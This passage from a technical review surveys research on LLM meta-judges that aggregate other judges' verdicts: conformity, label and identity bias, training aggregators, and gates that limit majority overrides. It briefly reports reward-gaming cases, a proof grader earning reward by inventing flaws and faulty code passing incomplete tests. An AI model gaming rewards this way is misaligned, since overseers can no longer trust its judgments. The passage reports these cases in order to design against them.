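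Under Proof-Before-Preference, the paper's measure of anchoring still reached 0.77 for Qwen with true labels and between 0.50 and 0.63 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen with placebo labels. These ratios exaggerate the problem, because the share of verdicts for the favored summary rose by at most one percentage point. Qwen's 0.77 comes from a rise of 1 point for one summary and 0.3 points for the other.

The protocol also rated 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs as ties. That was mostly right for these near-equal summaries, but a method that nearly always outputs "tie" will look resistant to labels. Pairs with a clear winner would be a harder test.

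A meta-judge could follow the same sequence. It would first write down which claims in the pool it can confirm in the code, and receive the verdicts and the count only after those notes were locked. For the patch, it would have recorded the failing input before learning that five judges had approved.

### Which group the peers belong to

A label can change a majority's influence even when it gives no information about competence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, questions that they had answered correctly alone. Before answering again, each model saw seven scripted peers choose the same wrong option. The peers gave only a letter and no rationale, so this is indirect evidence about combining rationales.

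With no group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer on 13.3% of trials. The table shows the rate when the prompt assigned both the model and its peers to groups.

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

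The figures for human peers and for the model's own family could differ from 13.3% by chance, but the other four differences are clear. The meaningless colors had the largest effect. Discounting outsiders happened to help because the peers were always wrong, but a peer's color didn't indicate whether it was right.

The dissenter's group label also mattered. When one peer from the other group gave the right answer, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged across the three kinds of group. A right answer from a peer in the majority's group made almost no difference. If this carried over to evaluations, a prompt that named the 9-result judge as the only one from a rival company could make the meta-judge more likely to side with the five approvals.

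Asking the models to reason before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and made most of the group effects too small to detect. Removing the labels takes less compute because it needs no extra reasoning.

#### Adding correct peers

Even with the names removed, a model can still see which answer most peers gave. In a separate test without group labels, between one and five of the seven peers gave the right answer. The table shows how often models of different sizes adopted the wrong one.

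| Model size | 0 correct peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters (2 models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion (6 models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more (4 models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models mostly kept their own answers until three or four peers had the right one, so it may help to hide from a small meta-judge how many judges gave each verdict, as well as their names.

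### "Mine" and "theirs"

Some systems use the same model as judge and meta-judge, so one rationale in the pool is the meta-judge's own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied this situation in debates, where a model sees its own previous answer next to a peer's and then answers again. For cases where the two answers differed, they calculated the share in which the model switched to the peer's answer minus the share in which it kept its own.

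In their theory, this gap has two parts:

gap = (belief difference + identity bias) / total belief

The belief difference is how much more the model already believed the peer's answer than its own. The identity bias is the extra weight it gives an answer because that answer is labelled "peer" or "self". In debates between copies of the same model, the belief difference should average zero, so any remaining gap should come from the labels.

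On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5 32B strongly favored the peer, with a gap of 0.608. Removing the labels reduced the gap to 0.024. The labels made the models lean towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But removing them didn't always produce balance. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B's gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, about as far in the other direction.

With anonymity, Qwen abandoned right answers for wrong ones 64.3% less often, but it also replaced wrong answers with right ones 14.9% less often. The net effect depends on how common each kind of change was without anonymity. For example, if there were 30 harmful changes and 60 useful ones, anonymity would prevent about 19 harmful changes and 9 useful ones, for a net gain in right answers. If there were 10 harmful changes and 60 useful ones, it would prevent about 6 harmful changes and 9 useful ones, for a net loss.

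### When the hidden information is useful

If judges' names stand for measured accuracy, hiding them prevents the meta-judge from giving more accurate judges extra weight. The developer could replace each name with a track record, such as "right on 90 of 100 earlier cases", based on the developer's own tests and not on the judge's claims. Models also respond to claims they can't verify. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, giving the peers a safety credential raised the rate at which models conformed to the peers' wrong answer from 13.3% to 19.6%, although the credential was irrelevant to the questions.

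An accurate vote count matters most when the meta-judge cannot check the case itself. Without the code, the five-to-two split is some of the best evidence it has about the patch. Merging duplicate claims loses little when the meta-judge has the code, because the five approvals all rest on the same input. If the approving judges had tested five different inputs, the merged pool would still contain five separate claims.

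Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, measured what judges gain and lose from outside information. Four judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They could infer the replacement from the two documents' titles, dates and summaries, and in some conditions they also saw an entry from an official record of replacements. The study is indirect evidence about hiding verdicts from a meta-judge, since the record is not another judge's opinion.

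Hiding a correct record made the judges miss more outdated citations. They caught 47 or 48 of the 48 with the record and between 31 and 46 without it. The record also prevented most false alarms about older documents that were still valid. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

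| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning stated that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. With it, three judges regained most of their lost catches, though the improvement was not statistically clear for Claude, which had fewer to regain. Their false alarms on valid documents also returned, even where the record was right. Those judges seem to have ignored the record instead of weighing it against the texts, so the warning had much the same effect as hiding the record.

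A developer can also ask the meta-judge for a blind verdict, save it, and then ask again in a second call that reveals the names, scores and count. The reveal-after results suggest that the second verdict may change easily, although those judges had started with misleading labels rather than none. Saving the first verdict lets the developer see any change. The code is the same in both calls, so if the meta-judge finds the 9-result fault while blind and then approves the patch after seeing the count, running that input will show which verdict was right.

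## Training the meta-judge and limiting when it may override the vote

Telling a model not to defer to others can also stop it from accepting useful corrections, as Brown and colleagues found. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures this trade-off for six remedies in 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence is indirect because the models answered questions instead of judging work.

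Each model first answered every question alone. It then answered again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer. The researchers scripted the peers to be wrong on some questions and right on others, which gives two rates:

resistance = share of its right answers that a model keeps when the peers agree on a wrong one

receptivity = share of its wrong answers that a model replaces when the peers agree on the right one

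A model that ignores its peers has a resistance of 100% and a receptivity of 0%, and one that always follows them has the reverse. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6%. The models followed their peers more on SimpleQA, where resistance averaged 17.8% and receptivity 94.3%. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts that a model either remembers or doesn't, so the models were less able to check the answers.

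### Why firmness costs corrections

The table shows how each remedy changed the two rates on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five remedies require an immediate answer, and all of them raise resistance but lower receptivity. On a plot of resistance against receptivity, their results and those of the unaided models fall close to one downward line. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off. It tells the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it can name, but its results fall close to the same line.

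They attribute this to the model having only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on. An instruction can make the model favor one or the other, but the model can't distinguish a confident group that is wrong from one that is right, so it favors the same side in both cases.

Whether this lean improves accuracy depends on how often the peers are right when they contradict the model. Suppose they contradict it on 100 questions and are right on 80. At the rates in the table, Reflection would save about 2 right answers and lose about 12 corrections. The gains and losses would be equal only if the peers were wrong about twice as often as they were right, which is unlikely with competent judges.

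When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning gives it a third input. The small gains in the table could be due to chance, but on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, the gains were clear: resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the 37 subjects that mostly test recall, neither rate clearly changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that these models usually got wrong, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10, much like the other remedies.

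The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result, though a person who knew only the criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. They recommend that a model derive the answer itself, when it can, before it sees its peers' answers. For the page-count patch, a meta-judge would calculate what the function returns for a few inputs, including one that divides exactly, before reading the pool of rationales.

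### Training on pools where the vote is wrong

Training can also teach a model when to trust a pool. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM, to combine candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The training works as follows:

1. Qwen3-1.7B solves each of about 40,000 problems 128 times, and a program divides the solutions into 16 sets of eight.
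2. The program compares the most common answer in each set with the answer key. A set is hard if that answer is wrong and easy if it is right.
3. The training data includes every hard set and, in the main version, half as many easy ones.
4. A second copy of the model reads the problem and the eight solutions. The prompt warns that any, all or none of them may be right and asks for a final solution, so the model works in conclude mode.
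5. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each set, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely.

The table gives accuracy in percent on four competitions, including the results for other training mixes.

| Method | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no pool | 50.91 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 22.84 |
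| Voting | 67.92 | 45.89 | 29.01 | 26.72 |
| Untrained aggregation | 63.57 | 44.85 | 29.52 | 27.91 |
| Trained on hard sets only | 64.22 | 46.06 | 27.80 | 28.73 |
| Trained with 5 easy sets per 100 hard | 68.93 | 48.65 | 33.31 | 31.91 |
| Trained with 50 easy sets per 100 hard | 70.69 | 50.00 | 33.34 | 32.07 |
| Trained on all sets (270 easy per 100 hard) | 66.20 | 46.70 | 30.01 | 28.94 |

On AIME24, untrained aggregation does worse than voting, while the main trained version beats voting by 2.77 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so this lead amounts to less than one problem. The trained version's lead is larger on the other three competitions, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

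The mix of easy and hard sets affects whether training helps. When trained only on hard sets, the model scores below the majority vote on AIME24 and below its untrained version on HMMT24. Zhao and colleagues note that rewards are sparse on hard sets, and when all eight attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from. Training on every set also leaves the model below the vote on AIME24, probably because following the majority already earns most of the reward. Mixes with 5 to 50 easy sets per 100 hard ones all work about equally well.

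AggLM improves on voting most when few solutions share the most common answer, and roughly ties with it when many do. Extra training on the problems doesn't explain the improvement, since training the solver on the same data barely changed its accuracy on AIME24. AggLM's advantage also carried over to solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, where it beat voting by 0.8 points on AIME24 and 8.4 on HMMT24. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how many correct votes AggLM overturned.

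### Training a model to select

Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained the same small model to select from 2 to 16 candidate solutions, rewarding it for choosing a correct one. Each set of candidates included at least one correct solution, and at most half were correct.

Training raised the selector's accuracy on AIME24 from 48.75% to 65.00%. Voting scored 63.33%, and the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs. On HMMT25, the trained selector clearly beat voting, 36.25% to 25.00%.

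Training a model to select a solution takes less compute than training it to write one, because a program can check every candidate once, in advance, whereas each newly written solution needs its own check. But a selector cannot return a right answer when every candidate is wrong, and this one's training data included no such sets.

Gains were smaller on programming problems. Training on code raised accuracy from 34.72% to 36.84%, still below the 41.24% reached by an untrained model with 8 billion parameters. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the reward, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. The faulty page-count patch would earn full reward if the only test used 10 results with 3 per page.

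Neither recipe can be applied directly to a meta-judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". If at most half the verdicts in each training pool are right, the vote can be right only through a lucky tie-break, and a model could earn every reward by siding with the minority. AggLM's main mix has two wrong votes for every right one, so always opposing the vote would succeed two-thirds of the time. This shortcut doesn't work on mathematics problems, because knowing that the most common answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. A developer training on verdicts would need a mix in which a model can't score well just by always following or always opposing the majority.

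### Training without an answer key

Both methods need answers that a program can check. For an essay or a piece of advice, the nearest substitute is a human preference. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used human preferences to train a 14-billion-parameter judge. Several strong models first evaluated pairs of answers independently, then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, the discussion went to a final judge. The researchers kept about 8,500 transcripts whose verdict matched the human preference and trained the smaller model to write similar ones.

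A further stage of training used four rewards. One discourages harmful overrides by giving its strongest penalty when discussion turns a correct initial majority into a wrong final verdict. This reward also covers decisions to skip discussion. Without it, accuracy fell from 91.33% to 88.64% on RewardBench and from 87.54% to 85.16% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences. Another reward partly counteracts the penalty by giving a wrong final verdict 0.7 points out of 1 if the majority just before it was right.

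Training on discussions also worked better than training on independent evaluations combined by vote. Before the reward stage, the judge trained on discussions scored 89.53% on RewardBench and 83.77% on RM-Bench, compared with 88.50% and 78.56% for the one trained on combined evaluations. These results suggest that preference labels can train a model to weigh several opinions. But Qian and colleagues' judge writes all the opinions itself, so the results don't show that it could weigh opinions written by other judges.

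Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model to evaluate other judgments one at a time. A judge writes several critiques of the same answers, each with scores. The second model estimates whether each critique is right, and only the half it rates highest count in the vote. Because it reads each critique separately, it can't be influenced by the order of the critiques or the size of the majority, but it also can't combine two critiques.

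Training that rewards only the verdict can also reinforce bad reasons, such as those *R-Align* found behind correct verdicts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a proof grader, which could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The remedy was to train a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, then use that model's feedback to train the grader.

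Training labels can also build in majority anchoring. Silva and colleagues list majority voting among the ways researchers choose the preferred judgments for training, and a meta-judge trained on such labels learns to reproduce the vote it is supposed to correct. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), which trained small models to combine ten judges' scores, found that corrupted preference data undermined even sophisticated ways of combining the scores. None of these studies trains a meta-judge on whole pools of independent rationales about open-ended work, so it is unknown whether AggLM's gains would carry over to that setting.

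### A gate that decides when to override

A developer can instead leave the meta-judge untrained and restrict when it may override the vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, GPT-4o read debates between three models and was wrong more often than right when it overturned the majority vote. The paper's alternative is a gate, a small statistical model that estimates the probability that the minority is right. The system overrides the vote only if this probability exceeds a threshold.

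The gate consists of decision trees and doesn't read the debate itself. It receives 22 measurements:

- Ten describe behaviour in the debate, such as how often the models changed position, how many endorsements each side received, and whether the minority kept its answer and added new arguments.
- Four describe the voting, such as the number of different answers before and after the debate.
- Eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning, including a score from 1 to 5 for each side and whether the minority found an error in the majority's argument.

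The table compares GPT-4o's decisions with the gate's on the same 1,754 questions. The last two rows show the gate with some of its measurements removed.

| Who decides | Right flips | Wrong flips | Flip precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 points |
| Gate, all measurements | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 points |
| Gate without debate behaviour | 35 | 15 | 70.0% | +1.14 points |
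| Gate with only GPT-4o's assessments | 17 | 7 | 70.8% | +0.57 points |

The gate does better because it rarely overrides the vote. In the 175 cases where the minority was right, the gate corrected the vote 39 times and GPT-4o did so 70 times, but GPT-4o's extra corrections did not make up for its mistakes. The comparison favours the gate, which had labelled examples and a tuned threshold, while GPT-4o had neither. GPT-4o might also have beaten the majority vote if it had been allowed to override only when it was very confident.

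The reported gain is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six question sets using the same predictions on which they reported the results. The best single threshold for all six sets gives a gain of 1.08 points, but it was also chosen with hindsight. The gate did best on school mathematics, where it made 11 right flips and no wrong ones. On commonsense questions, where several answers can be plausible, it made three right flips and two wrong ones.

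This gate would have much less information if the rationales were independent, because judges who never saw one another's views produce no changes of position or endorsements to measure. The row with only GPT-4o's assessments is the closest to this case, and it shows a third of the full gain.

#### Requiring agreement before an override

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested a simpler rule for overriding the vote on 150 competition mathematics problems. Three open-weight models each gave 16 answers to a problem, and each model's most common answer won its vote. That answer was overridden only if at least *k* of eight further attempts agreed on a different one, with *k* from 5 to 8. These attempts were more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or reasoning by another model.

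More reasoning by the same model rarely led to an override. Running programs was more useful, and with *k* = 5 it corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned 0.67 correct ones. With *k* = 6, it corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones.

Another model's reasoning helped when that model was more accurate than the voters. But adding either stronger model to the weakest one gave lower accuracy than a vote over the stronger model's eight attempts. The same could be true of a strong meta-judge that reads weak judges' rationales, so a developer should compare it with several fresh judgments by the same strong model.

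Requiring more agreement reduces the number of overrides but doesn't reliably make them more accurate. For the more accurate helpers, flip precision fell from 84% at a threshold of seven of eight to 54% at eight of eight, although the unanimous overrides came from only five problems. A developer therefore has to measure flip precision at each threshold.

*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) likewise reports that most direct attempts to correct a wrong majority fail. Its method starts from the vote and cautiously adds evidence to it, which corrects some of the wrong votes.

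### An order of steps

These results suggest a procedure that uses the meta-judge last and only where needed. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, though often on answers instead of evaluations.

1. Record each judge's verdict and rationale before it sees anyone else's. Shu's experiment on judgments of code supports this step, because one round of exposure removed nearly all disagreement.
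2. Run the available checks. A program tries every input that a rationale claims will fail, along with any existing tests. Ma and Zhang tested running code on mathematics. Where no program can check an objection, a model can examine it separately, as Nie and colleagues did with proofs.
3. Vote. If the checks have not settled the case, a program counts the verdicts. Many studies have tested voting on evaluations.
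4. Send only disputed cases to the meta-judge. It works through the case first, then reads the pool in shuffled or rotated order, and overrides the vote only if it passes a gate. Researchers have tested parts of this step, mostly on answers, but not the whole.

In the second step, a decisive check should settle the case instead of counting as one more vote. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one of seven votes with a verifier's verdict, which can change the result only when a single vote decides it. In those cases, accuracy rose by 24.2 points with one model as the verifier and fell by 11.2 points when the two models swapped roles.

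The program should also check every distinct objection, however few judges raised it. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), judges looked for faulty steps in a piece of reasoning. A majority vote found only 38% to 63% of the faults, because the judges seldom named exactly the same step. Keeping every fault that any judge reported captured most of the benefit of having several judges. Having the judges deliberate over the combined list did better than simply keeping it in four of six panels and worse in two.

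*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is the clearest test of the fourth step, escalating only disagreements. Two models answer a question, and the system consults a full panel of four only if their answers differ. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.1 to 3.4 calls instead of four, depending on how hard the questions were. But the system sent disputed questions to more models, not to one that read rationales. Hamdi and colleagues' adjudicator does read rationales in disputed cases, and *CollabEval* (2026) uses a final judge when discussion fails to produce a consensus.

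A split vote alone doesn't justify an override. *DiscernBench* (2026) had three specialist models recommend how an AI agent should act inside an institution. A majority vote generally led to fewer unnecessary escalations than a model that combined the recommendations. In one routine case, the combining model gave a single specialist's concern more weight than two steady recommendations to cooperate. However, the vote gave no result when all three specialists disagreed.

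Restricting the meta-judge to disputed cases also makes rotation practical. If 30% of cases are disputed, seven rotations add an average of 2.1 calls per case instead of seven.

Unanimous mistakes still go uncorrected unless a check in the second step catches them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, has the same limit because escalation cannot correct errors that both judges share. A developer can estimate how common unanimous mistakes are by having people check a random sample of the unanimous cases. The developer can also use this labelled sample, along with some disputed cases, to set the gate's threshold.
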